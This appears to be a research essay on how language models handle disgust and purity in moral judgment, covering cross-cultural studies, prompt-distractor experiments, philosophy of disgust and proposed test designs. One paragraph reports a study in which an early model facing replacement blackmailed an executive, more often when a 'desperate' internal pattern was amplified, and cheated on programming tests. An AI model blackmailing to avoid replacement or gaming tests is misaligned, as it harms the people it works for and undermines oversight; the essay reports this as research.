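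The GPT models underestimated purity in most countries, so lacking a body could still explain the 0.3 points that the two countries share in this example. But the models also underestimated equality in most countries, and the equality statements are about things like everyone earning the same amount of money. Lacking a body can't explain that error, so it may not be needed to explain the purity error.

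Defenders of the bodily explanation can reply that people in different cultures learn different bodily reactions. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Moral Foundations Theory as holding that growing up in a culture shapes any innate moral sense. A child who learns that meat is forbidden after a death may come to feel sick at the sight of it, while a child in Chicago feels nothing. On this view, lacking a body would cause larger errors for cultures where people have learned to attach more revulsion to moral rules.

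This claim is plausible about people, but it doesn't mean that having a body would solve the problem. An Irish reader has a body but wouldn't feel what the Brahmin feels, because they were raised differently. People are often wrong about other groups' values. Atari points out that American liberals and conservatives misjudge each other in predictable ways, though their bodies are alike. To estimate the Brahmin's judgment, the Irish reader needs much the same information as a language model does.

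The reply also doesn't explain why the pattern appears for equality and for rules about cooperation. And if moral judgment depends more on trained disgust in some cultures than in others, the little evidence available suggests those cultures are Western, since Salvo and colleagues found a stronger link between disgust and moral judgment in Western samples than in East and Southeast Asian ones.

Trained reactions might matter more when they outlast belief in the rule that produced them. Someone who has left a religion that forbids pork may no longer think eating it is wrong, but may still feel sick at the smell and so judge a pork-eater slightly more harshly. A model given only the person's stated beliefs would miss this. National averages can't reveal such errors because they combine people who still hold the belief with people who have kept only the feeling.

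## Do disgusting details in a prompt change a model's moral verdict?

In experiments on incidental disgust, people judged stories after smelling or tasting something unpleasant. A model cannot feel sick at a smell, so the closest researchers can come to these experiments is to describe a foul smell in its prompt before asking for a moral verdict.

Unlike a person sitting in a smelly room, a model only reads about the smell or receives a photograph of garbage converted into numbers, and it has no bodily reaction. The closest human comparison is therefore writing about a disgusting memory, which had almost no effect on people's judgments (d = 0.04). People can also tell that a smell in the room has nothing to do with the story, whereas a model gets both in the same prompt, and developers generally train models to use what the prompt contains.

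### Unpleasant passages before moral questions

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short passages and 30 photographs that people had rated for pleasantness. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse bad behavior. One neutral passage describes untangling your hair after a party. In one unpleasant passage, a drunk man who smells of urine and old sweat grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

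The researchers put each passage before three sets of moral questions:

- 1,367 short dilemmas with two possible actions, about half of which had a clearly moral option
- 500 everyday situations to label as good, acceptable or wrong
- 250 long posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly

They tested three small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. The table shows the averages for the everyday situations and the clear dilemmas.

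| | No passage | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels the situation "wrong"** | | | | |
| Gemma | 51% | 34% | 47% | 99.7% |
| Llama | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |
| **Chooses the clearly moral action** | | | | |
| Gemma | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Llama | 96% | 74% | 75% | 66% |
| Qwen | 98% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
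| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Gemma's "wrong" answers rose by 48 percentage points, the largest effect on labels, and Llama's moral choices fell by 30 points, the largest effect on actions. But Llama's moral choices also fell by 21 points after neutral passages, so only nine of the 30 points can be due to unpleasantness. The other models' moral choices fell by only one to three points between neutral and unpleasant passages.

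The evidence for an effect on labels is much stronger. All four models labelled more situations wrong after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones, by 24 points for Llama, 25 for GPT-4.1, 38 for Qwen and 53 for Gemma.

After the unpleasant passages, Gemma labelled almost everything as wrong, whereas without a passage it gave the label "good" an average probability of 28%. It had stopped telling good behaviour from bad, which is too extreme to be a harsher version of its normal judgment. The position of the passage may have contributed. The researchers put it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that often give a model a role to play) for the everyday situations and in the question itself for the dilemmas, but they did not test how much the position matters.

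The results for actions also fit poorly with the amplification hypothesis. If unpleasant passages made a model's moral standards stricter, the model should choose the moral action more often. Instead, the models judged other people's behaviour more harshly and, if anything, made slightly worse choices themselves, which looks more like a general shift towards negative responses than stricter moral standards.

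On the long Reddit posts, the direction of the effect varied between models. Qwen became more lenient, with its probability of blaming the writer falling from 63% after neutral passages to 37% after unpleasant ones. GPT-4.1's probability rose from 8% to 12%, which was not statistically significant, and Llama's hardly changed. The models' explanations appealed to purity and the other moral foundations about as much as before.

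Photographs had much smaller effects. In three small models that accept images, unpleasant photographs lowered the choice of the clearly moral action by 0.5 to 1.4 points compared with neutral ones.

### Disgust or just unpleasantness?

The study cannot isolate disgust, because people had rated the passages for pleasantness and intensity but not for particular emotions. The train station passage combines a foul smell with a threatening stranger, and either could affect the model's verdict.

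Shaw and colleagues also averaged each passage's results over the models. All ten unpleasant passages made the label "wrong" more likely, by up to 44 points. Disgust isn't necessary for the effect unless all ten happen to be disgusting. The researchers did not group the passages by emotion, so the results don't show whether foul smells have a larger effect than other unpleasant experiences.

Some of the changes have little to do with emotion. In the dilemmas without a clearly moral option, the researchers measured how far each passage moved the model's answer in either direction. GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 10 points after pleasant passages or neutral ones, such as a description of tangled hair, and 11 points after unpleasant ones. Qwen's moved by 20 or 21 points after all three kinds.

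### The "disgusted" pattern inside Claude

If a description of filth affects a model's verdict through something like an emotion, the model's internal activity should show signs of that emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such signs in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "disgusted". The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, through things like behaviour, dialogue and physical sensations.

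The researchers used these stories to find a pattern of internal activity for each emotion, much as Yu and colleagues found their "directions" for purity. The pattern for "disgusted" probably comes partly from descriptions of nausea and gagging in the text the model learned from.

The patterns respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user mentioned 1,000 in an otherwise identical message.

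The researchers then strengthened or weakened some of the patterns to see how the model's behaviour changed. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect depends on the particular emotion and not just how pleasant it is. In a programming test, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often even when its writing showed no sign of emotion.

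This makes it plausible that the "disgusted" pattern could influence moral verdicts, but it is not direct evidence, because the behaviours tested were blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and choices between activities, and none involved judging another person's act.

Unlike a human mood, the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state. Earlier text can still influence them, though. The "happy" pattern was weaker during the same sentence about an anniversary party when the user had described their marriage as going badly than when they had described it as going well. A foul smell mentioned early in a prompt could affect a later verdict in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

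### Making a model "disgusted"

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of disgust on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They either told a model in the prompt that it was feeling disgusted or added a disgust pattern to its internal activity. The models then rated various acts, such as a man cooking and eating his dead dog, on how wrong they were and how much punishment they deserved.

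Disgust generally made the models' verdicts harsher, though the size of the effect varied by model and method. Verdicts were still harsher for acts the models judged more harmful. However, the researchers compared disgust only with a neutral state, so sadness or fear might have had the same effect. Olatunji and colleagues criticised earlier experiments on people for the same weakness.

When the researchers told a model about an emotion, its written reasoning was usually calm and worked out how someone with that emotion would act. When they changed the model's internal activity instead, the reasoning itself sounded emotional. Tak and colleagues call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

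The difference was clearest with fear. One small Qwen model refused almost every gamble when told it was even mildly afraid. With a fear pattern added instead, it became more cautious, but its choices still depended on the size of the prize. The first result looks like the model acting out a simple belief about frightened people.

Disgust also made most of the models reject more unfair offers in a bargaining game, as it had in some experiments with people. Tak and colleagues suggest this result may be so consistent because the game is famous and the models' training data included descriptions of how emotions affect it.

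More capable models may react less to emotional wording. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "Feeling remorse" to 4,678 descriptions of debatable behaviour from the same Reddit forum. Negative emotions lowered a small Qwen model's acceptability ratings by 1.15 points on a seven-point scale, GPT-5.1's by 0.24 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.17. Disgust and anger lowered the ratings strongly across the models as a group, but remorse raised them.

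In that experiment, though, the person being judged feels the emotion, not the judge. When someone acts "out of disgust", the disgust is a motive, so a judge might reasonably take it into account. Four human raters found the behaviour slightly more acceptable on average when a negative emotion was added, but four people are too few to show how people generally react.

Larger models also aren't reliably less affected by irrelevant passages. In Shaw and colleagues' clear dilemmas, a Gemma model about seven times larger than the main one chose the moral action 11 percentage points less often after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones. The smaller model chose it only two points less often.

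### Why would a model react more than a person?

In people, the effect of incidental disgust is close to zero after correction for publication bias. Even the uncorrected average of d = 0.11 would raise the share of people who condemn a borderline act only from 50% to about 54%, assuming normally distributed ratings. The smallest increase in "wrong" labels from neutral to unpleasant passages was 24 points.

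The comparison is rough because the probability that a model gives to a one-word answer is not the same as the share of people who choose it, and a slight influence can change that probability a lot when the model is almost undecided. The passages were also unpleasant in more ways than one. Still, if the models' labels are at all informative, the models reacted too strongly to the smell, although we might expect a system that cannot feel sick to react too weakly. A model that completely ignored the smell would predict people's verdicts better than these models did.

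One possible explanation is that the extra text distracts the models, as their answers to the ambiguous dilemmas suggest. Another is that the passage's unpleasant words may make a negative answer such as "wrong" more likely whatever the question is, which would explain why Gemma gave a negative verdict on nearly everything.

The models may also have learned from text to associate bad experiences with bad behaviour. Novels and news reports describe people who are cruel or unfair after something bad happens to them, and the early disgust experiments received plenty of attention. Some of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In one case, Qwen wrote that the user might be in a bad mood because a roommate did not value cleanliness. Shaw and colleagues think that texts may often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, and that a model trained to produce likely text would learn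 this.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help. With that instruction, Llama chose the moral action 64% of the time after unpleasant passages, compared with 66% without it. Schnall and colleagues argued that people can set a feeling aside once they know where it came from, but this would not apply to a model that is reacting to words rather than to a feeling.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could write passages of equal length about a blocked drain, a lonely evening, a hand in ice water and an ordinary errand. People would first rate the passages to check that the three unpleasant ones were equally unpleasant. Models would then read a passage and judge purity violations, other wrongs and something outside morality, such as the quality of an essay.

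- If models are only distracted, the errand should change their answers about as much as the other passages, with no consistent direction.
- If the tone carries over, all three unpleasant passages should make models harsher, about essays as well as about people.
- If models have learned that disgust affects moral judgment, the drain should have the largest effect, especially on purity violations.

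The third result would not show whether the model was following a story about disgusted people or had only learned that words like "filthy" and "immoral" often appear together. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a copy of a small open model on invented reports that disgust makes people more lenient. If the copy then became more lenient after reading about the drain, it would be following the story.

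## When is a difference from human judgment an error?

Most researchers who test models on moral questions treat people's answers as the correct ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of online raters or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference. Comparing a model with people makes sense if the question is what people think, but it is harder to defend if the question is whether an act is wrong, because disgust once led many people to condemn interracial marriage.

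### Three standards

A model can misjudge an act in three ways:

- **Prediction:** it is wrong about what a particular group of people would judge.
- **Understanding:** it is wrong about why the act offends them.
- **Correctness:** it reaches the wrong verdict about the act itself.

Suppose a man dies in hospital, and his family's religion requires them to bury his body whole. After a post-mortem, the hospital secretly keeps a small piece of tissue for research and later burns it, and the family then finds out.

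One model correctly predicts that the family will condemn the hospital, but attributes this to fear of infection. The family actually objects because they believe that the body belongs to God and that they owe it a complete burial. The model would wrongly expect them to mind less if the hospital had sterilised the tissue.

A second model explains the belief accurately but wrongly predicts that all five relatives will object. Two of them have left the religion and would gladly have donated the tissue.

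A third model correctly describes everyone's reactions and reasons, and its answer is that the hospital did nothing wrong because the research might help other patients. Someone else might object that the hospital wronged the dead man by ignoring what he would have wanted. This is a moral disagreement, which a survey of the family can't resolve.

Some researchers now test models' moral understanding separately from their verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving them for appropriate reasons. It credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide competence into five abilities: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing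 them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing.

Most existing tests reveal little about the first ability. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all use short stories that already highlight what matters morally, whereas in a real hospital a family's religion might be one line in a long medical file. None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

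A test of whether a model understands purity should separate filth from sacrilege. Kollareth and Russell, in *Disgust and the Sacred*, gave Americans and Indians stories about sacred or non-sacred violations, each with or without pathogens. Researchers could give models the same four kinds of story and ask why each one offends people. Answers that mentioned germs in every case would confuse reverence for the sacred with concern about hygiene.

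### Is revulsion evidence that an act is wrong?

Philosophers disagree about whether disgust can help anyone meet the third standard. Depending on the answer, a model that feels no disgust may lack a source of moral knowledge or only a source of error.

The bioethicist Leon Kass made the best-known case for disgust after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argues roughly as follows:

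1. People are horrified by acts such as father-daughter incest, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh.
2. Nobody can give an argument that fully accounts for this horror, but that doesn't make the horror suspect.
3. Repugnance can therefore express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words.
4. Widespread repugnance is evidence of a real violation, so anyone who calls it mere timidity or superstition has to prove it.

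Kass concludes that we should take revulsion at human cloning seriously. He concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. He also argues against cloning on other grounds, for example that it would confuse a child's identity and turn having children into a kind of manufacturing.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Kass's examples also include rape and murder, where the harm to the victim explains why the act is wrong, even if no argument conveys its horror. Only acts without an obvious victim could show that repugnance detects wrongs that reasons miss, and people disagree most about those acts. *Reasons reflection and repugnance* objects to the third step, arguing that wise people trust an intuition over reflection only if they developed it through reflection, training and experience and continue to check it.

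The philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Daniel Kelly reject disgust as a moral guide. Their arguments differ in detail but can be combined:

1. Disgust evolved to protect people from poison and disease.
2. People learn from their society what else to find disgusting.
3. Societies use disgust to enforce their norms and to degrade outsiders.
4. People can therefore be disgusted by an act whether or not it is wrong, so disgust alone is no reason to condemn it.

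Kelly (2015), in *Disgust, Racism and the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, proposes that two mechanisms, one for monitoring food and one for avoiding infection, merged during human evolution to form disgust. People also come to feel disgust when they see it on one another's faces, which makes it easy for a group to teach its members what to avoid. As social life became more complicated, disgust began to motivate people to follow the group's rules.

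Nussbaum distinguishes disgust at "primary objects", such as faeces and corpses, from "projective disgust", in which people attribute the properties of those objects to other people. In a book excerpt reproduced in First Things' *Two kinds of disgust*, her examples are Nazis who likened Jews to maggots and the Indian caste system, which treated people who cleaned latrines and removed corpses as untouchable. She accepts that disgust is a useful warning about spoiled milk. She mainly objects to using disgust to justify laws, while Kelly denies that it justifies any moral conclusion.

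### The defence of disgust

Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, describes two common replies to the sceptics. The first is that their reasoning would discredit every emotion, since anger and empathy also have evolutionary histories, vary between cultures and sometimes mislead people. The second is that their objections show only that disgust can mislead people about morality, not that it usually does.

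Nussbaum has an answer to the first reply. In Sanchez's *Discussing Disgust*, an interview for the magazine Reason, she argues that anger involves a thought about harm that other people can examine. If someone murders my child, I can give you reasons to share my anger, but a person who finds gay men disgusting has no comparable reasons to offer.

*Foul Behavior* argues that disgust is an appropriate response to cheating, dishonesty and exploitation, because such conduct tends to spread and disgust leads people to shun those who engage in it. Nussbaum distrusts even this kind of disgust, partly because it makes people want to get away from a problem instead of fixing it, as when her disgust at American politicians makes her fantasise about moving to Finland. The paper's argument also assumes that people feel disgust at cheats, but the experiments on wrongdoing without filth or gore suggest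 that much of what people report as disgust is anger.

Plakias (2018), in *The response model of moral disgust*, defends disgust more modestly. Disgust can be a fitting response to an act that breaks a norm, since such acts may encourage others to break it too, but it does not show that the act is wrong. On this view, a model without disgust might identify wrongdoing correctly but respond to it incompletely.

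Fischer gives disgust a larger role, as part of a rule of thumb that if something is disgusting and "we" wouldn't do it, it is wrong. The rule detects violations of a community's norms, so it is only as good as those norms. Fischer recommends judging it by its track record in each area of life. He imagines Steve, who is disgusted by gay sex and several other sexual practices but finds no good argument against any of them. Fischer thinks Steve should stop trusting his disgust about sex. Steve is also disgusted by dog fighting and factory farming, and he easily finds good reasons to think they are wrong, so he can go on trusting his disgust about the treatment of animals for a while, even in a new case where he has no argument yet.

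### Incest, corpses and forbidden couples

The example of incest seems to support Kass. He distrusts people who condemn it only for its genetic risks, and many readers will agree that inbreeding is not the main thing wrong with a father sleeping with his daughter. But a sceptic can give a reason that doesn't rest on feeling, which is the father's power over her. The harder case is Julie and Mark, the siblings whose story rules out any harm. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, anyone who calls their act acceptable because it is harmless has assumed that only harm can make an act wrong, which is the point in dispute. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the act is wrong.

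Fischer's test gives no clear answer about the siblings because the result depends on how broadly the relevant area is defined, and the test includes no rule for defining it. If the area is sex in general, disgust has a bad record and Steve should ignore it. If the area is sex within families, disgust has a much better record, because real cases often involve abuse.

Kass also counts mutilating a corpse among the acts that rightly horrify people. Yet he says people could change the custom of burying or cremating the dead with little harm to people. A family whose religion forbids cremation would disagree. Their revulsion at it might feel just like his revulsion at mutilation, so no one can tell from the feeling alone which revulsion reflects only a custom.

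Disgust at corpses can also fade when the moral facts stay the same. Scientific American's *Disgust Can Be Morally Valuable* describes medical students who became less disgusted by touching cold bodies after a few months of dissection, but not by touching the warm bodies of people who had just died. Dissection presumably had not taught them that desecrating a corpse is acceptable. Sceptics can still condemn the hospital in the earlier example, because it deceived the family and ignored the dead man's likely wishes. In that case, disgust would at least have been a useful warning that something important to the family was at stake.

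Kass's view does worst on interracial and same-sex couples. When revulsion at them was widespread, his fourth step would have required these couples to prove that their relationships were acceptable. He could reply that they have since done so, but many people suffered in the meantime. Nussbaum told Sanchez that some men who killed a gay man had their charge reduced from murder to manslaughter because his advances had disgusted them. Fischer's rule does a little better, because under it disgust loses its authority once people see that the arguments behind a norm are bad. But people who had never examined those arguments could still have been justified in trusting their disgust.

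These cases support treating disgust as a reason to look for a moral problem, but not as proof of one. The sceptics are right that disgust alone doesn't show whether something is wrong, since people can feel it both at a desecrated body and at a couple they despise. Their case against giving it any weight is weaker, especially where disgust has usually led people to good reasons.

### Free of a bias or blind to a value?

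Models condemned harmless taboo acts slightly less than people did, and they underestimated how much people in most countries care about purity. The underestimates are errors whether or not disgust is a good guide to morality, because the researchers had asked the models what those people believe. The milder condemnation is an error only if people were right to condemn the acts more strongly. Yan and colleagues take the human ratings as the standard when they call models' poor results on purity a "fundamental misalignment" with human values.

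A model's lenient judgment may reflect the absence of a prejudice, or it may leave out the respect owed to the dead. One way to tell is to add a moral reason to the case without making it more disgusting. Suppose the man in the hospital had asked in writing for a complete burial. A model that was lenient only because disgust didn't affect its judgment should now judge the hospital more harshly. If the request makes no difference, the model is leaving out something that most sceptics about disgust also care about.

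A language model that doesn't feel nausea can still reproduce prejudices rooted in disgust, because it learns from the writing of people who felt that disgust. It could, for example, repeat an old slur about a group's uncleanliness.

There may also be no single human verdict to match. Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining the judgments of reasonable people can produce an inconsistent result. The table shows an invented example with three relatives.

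| | Is the body sacred? | If it is sacred, must the family bury all of it? | Must the family bury all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Son | Yes | No | No |
| Brother | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each relative's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, so a model that matched the majority on every question would give contradictory answers.

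Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard allows for disagreement about burial, but somebody still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. In the United States in 1850, most people would probably have considered a defence of interracial marriage unacceptable.

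### Can a model question a taboo?

Moral progress has often required people to argue for things others found shocking. A model whose post-training reflected American opinion in 1850 might have refused to say there was nothing wrong with interracial couples. If today's norms also contain serious mistakes, today's models might be unable to help people find them.

How serious this is depends on what makes a model refuse. The small model OLMo-3 refused mainly in response to signs of harm, so a model trained that way might still be able to question a food taboo. Such training would be more of an obstacle where people believe that questioning a taboo is itself harmful, as many Americans in 1850 believed about racial taboos.

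Some taboos have good reasons behind them, so a model needs to be able to tell which ones should be abandoned, as well as being willing to question them. A model could produce a long list of questionable taboos without having this ability. It might also challenge a taboo only because the user seems to want it to, then defend the same taboo to the next user. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem identified by Haas and colleagues, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own.

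### Describing, respecting and endorsing

A model that advises people in many cultures can't apply Fischer's rule directly, because there is no single "we" whose norms it could use. It can use a norm in three ways, and each is judged by a different standard.

Describing a norm means saying what people believe and why, so a description should meet the standards of prediction and understanding. If the son in the hospital case asks how his relatives would feel about donating the body to a medical school, a model that plays down their objection to please him makes a factual error.

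Respecting a norm means taking it into account when acting. The model could help the family arrange a quick burial without praising cremation or claiming to share their beliefs. How far it should go depends on who would be harmed. Following the family's burial rules does little harm to other people, but helping the same family separate their daughter from a man of another caste would harm the couple. The model could refuse to help with that and still describe the family's belief accurately.

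Endorsing a norm means claiming that it is right. A model can represent the fact that a billion people hold a belief without endorsing it. A model may also decline to give a verdict, but it should not present this as neutrality if its practical advice already favours one side.

Current models may be worst at describing communities whose members disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that models matched people's verdicts where most people agreed, but missed the range of views where people were divided. For a divided family, a typical answer might therefore give the majority's view and leave out the two relatives who would have donated the tissue. The models also relied on fewer values than people did, and prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap.

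A good adviser would often have to ask what the dead man wanted, or whether his relatives agree, before giving advice. Only three of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information.

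## How could one measure a gap caused by lacking a body?

When a model has to describe what a community believes, an answer milder than the community's own is an error, but the size of the error doesn't reveal its cause. Researchers can't find the cause by comparing models with and without bodies, because no language model has one. They have to predict a pattern in a model's ratings that only a missing body would produce, and then look for it.

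### Five explanations for the same gap

A model might rate purity violations too mildly for at least five reasons, and several could apply at once.

| Explanation | Where errors should be largest | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Training text comes mostly from Western, secular writers | Communities that publish little online, on many moral topics | More text from those communities |
| Post-training discourages condemnation | Private conduct, especially when the model gives its own view | Different post-training of the same model |
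| Answers bunch around a typical answer | Extreme acts and divided communities | Asking for the full range of people's answers |
| Question format and refusals | Sexual or gruesome acts, in some wordings only | Other wordings, and separate counts of refusals |
| The model has no body | Acts with disgusting physical content, in every country and wording | Information about how such acts make people feel |

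Some evidence suggests that the training text is skewed. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* that multilingual models' judgments on personal and bioethical matters clustered around values typical of Western, rich and democratic countries. Zewail and colleagues also found that models estimated moral values less accurately outside the West.

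The direction of the error has also changed over time. *AI Psychometrics* reports that earlier models put more weight on purity, loyalty and authority than politically moderate Americans did. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave a similar questionnaire to four newer models, and three of them (GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro) put less weight on purity than people did. The two comparisons used different groups of people, which could account for some of the change. But none of the models had a body, so lacking one can't by itself explain why they erred in different directions.

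Post-training can change a model's values considerably. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained copies of the same models on different sets of example answers. Training on real chatbot conversations raised a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training a copy on machine-written examples instead made it more supportive of immigration, by 15 points. A later stage, in which models learn to favour the answers that raters prefer, usually changed little. The questions covered topics such as immigration and abortion, not disgust, but the same method would work for purity.

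### Answers that bunch together

Models often give less varied answers than people do. Researchers measure this with a spread ratio:

spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means the model always gives the same answer. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) calculates this ratio for 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. Each model received a description of a real respondent in about 60 words, including their age, religion and general outlook, and predicted that person's answer. The table follows one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the Tulu 3 series of post-training stages.

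| Stage | Spread ratio, Western countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After the final stage | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The first stage of post-training removed about half the overall spread in the model's answers but barely improved accuracy. It also created a gap between Western and other countries that the original model didn't have. Larger errors outside the West could come from post-training as well as from missing text. But the original model's answers varied too much, and its individual predictions were further off on average.

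Making models choose their words more randomly did not restore the spread. When Ziaei tried this with two models further trained on survey answers, the ratio rose by at most 0.03.

Bunching can also shift a model's average. One survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A Tulu model further trained on survey answers predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's predictions did not vary either. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44, so a prediction of 1 is 2.44 points too low. This error is larger than most errors about purity, and it has nothing to do with lacking a body.

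A model that gives the most common answer may miss the average by more on purity than on care or fairness, because people disagree about purity more. Suppose 60% of a community rate an act 0 out of 4 for wrongness and 40% rate it 4. The average is 1.6, so the model's answer of 0 is 1.6 points too low. If the percentages were reversed, the model would answer 4, which is 1.6 points too high.

Predicted answers can bunch together even without post-training or a language model. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models kept 67% to 85% of the variance in people's answers (variance is the square of the standard deviation), while a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, kept 72%. Any method that predicts a person's answer from limited information will tend towards the average. Removing safety training raised the figure for one model from 85% to 90% but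 lowered it for another from 67% to 45%, so such training doesn't always narrow a model's answers.

### Labels, wording and refusals

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models which of two groups a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the answers from a small Llama 2 model and 20% of those from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

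Such habits can look like moral views. In an earlier version of the experiment, the option that saved more people was "Case 1" about three-quarters of the time. A model that always chose "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more lives. Researchers can prevent this by putting each option first equally often.

Models' answers also depend on how they are asked for a verdict. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When asked "Should I pull the lever?" in a prompt that named the problem, GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time. When asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time. Most answers to the first question were refusals or gave no clear verdict, so the 14% figure does not mean that GPT-4o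 opposed pulling the lever.

Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice. But GPT-4o also said yes every time when the prompt described the dilemma in full instead of just naming it, so the words "should I" can't be the only trigger. GPT-4o almost never approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, however the question was worded.

Answers can also change over time. GPT-4o answered yes to the original question 30% of the time, but 14% of the time nine days later, although the prompt and the official model version were the same.

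Refusals are a particular problem for research on purity because many of the acts involve sex or corpses. In a study of consent by Almeida and colleagues, Claude 2.1 gave no usable answers about sexual consent, and the researchers dropped it from that analysis. If a model would rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 but refuses to rate the worst one, its average falls from 3 to 2.5, which makes it seem more lenient than it is.

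### Scenarios that separate filth from purity

Existing stories can't isolate the effect of bodily content, because psychologists often build disgust into the definition of purity. Gray and colleagues found that 87% of the articles they reviewed linked purity to things that cause disgust. One questionnaire item on purity is whether someone did something disgusting.

Olatunji and colleagues compared urinating on the door handle of someone's car with scratching the car with a key. Both acts are spiteful and damage the same kind of property. But only the first is bodily and counts as a purity violation, so the comparison can't show which of those two differences matters. *Different influences of moral violation with and without physical impurity* describes a brain study that separated physical disgust from immorality more cleanly, by comparing things that are disgusting but not immoral with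 acts that are immoral but not physically disgusting.

A test of models needs scenarios of four kinds, such as these:

| | Bodily content | No bodily content |
|---|---|---|
| Purity violation | A caretaker blows his nose on the cloth that covers a shrine | A caretaker polishes his motorbike with the cloth that covers a shrine |
| Other wrong | A cleaner claims pay for mopping up vomit that a colleague mopped up | A cleaner claims pay for sweeping up leaves that a colleague swept up |

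Researchers would then vary harm and religion within each kind. The caretaker could wash the cloth before anybody touches it in the harmless version, while in the harmful version a visitor touches it and falls ill, from the mucus in one case and the polish in the other. To remove religion, researchers could move the caretaker to a museum and replace the shrine cloth with an old wedding dress. The cleaner could work in a temple or an office, and the colleague could lose money or not.

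Every basic story has eight versions, because bodily content, harm and religion each have two levels. Forty purity stories and forty stories about other wrongs would give 640 scenarios, including 160 purity violations with bodily content and 160 without it.

The scenarios have to be new so that models can't repeat published results. Matched versions also create a problem, because Schröder and colleagues found that models often missed small changes in wording that greatly changed people's judgments. Suppose people condemn the nose-blowing more than the polishing, but a model rates both the same because it misses the change. The error would seem to come from the bodily content, when the real cause was the model's insensitivity to small changes in wording. To check for this, researchers should include pairs in which an equally small change matters for another reason, such as whether the caretaker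 had permission.

### What to ask people and models

People in several countries would rate how wrong, harmful, strange and disgusting each act is. Strangeness is included because Gray and colleagues think it explains much of what seems special about purity. The countries should differ in how much their people care about purity and how much they publish online, and the two should not always go together. Each country's sample should include both religious and non-religious people. If each person rated 20 scenarios, getting 50 ratings per scenario would require 1,600 people in each country.

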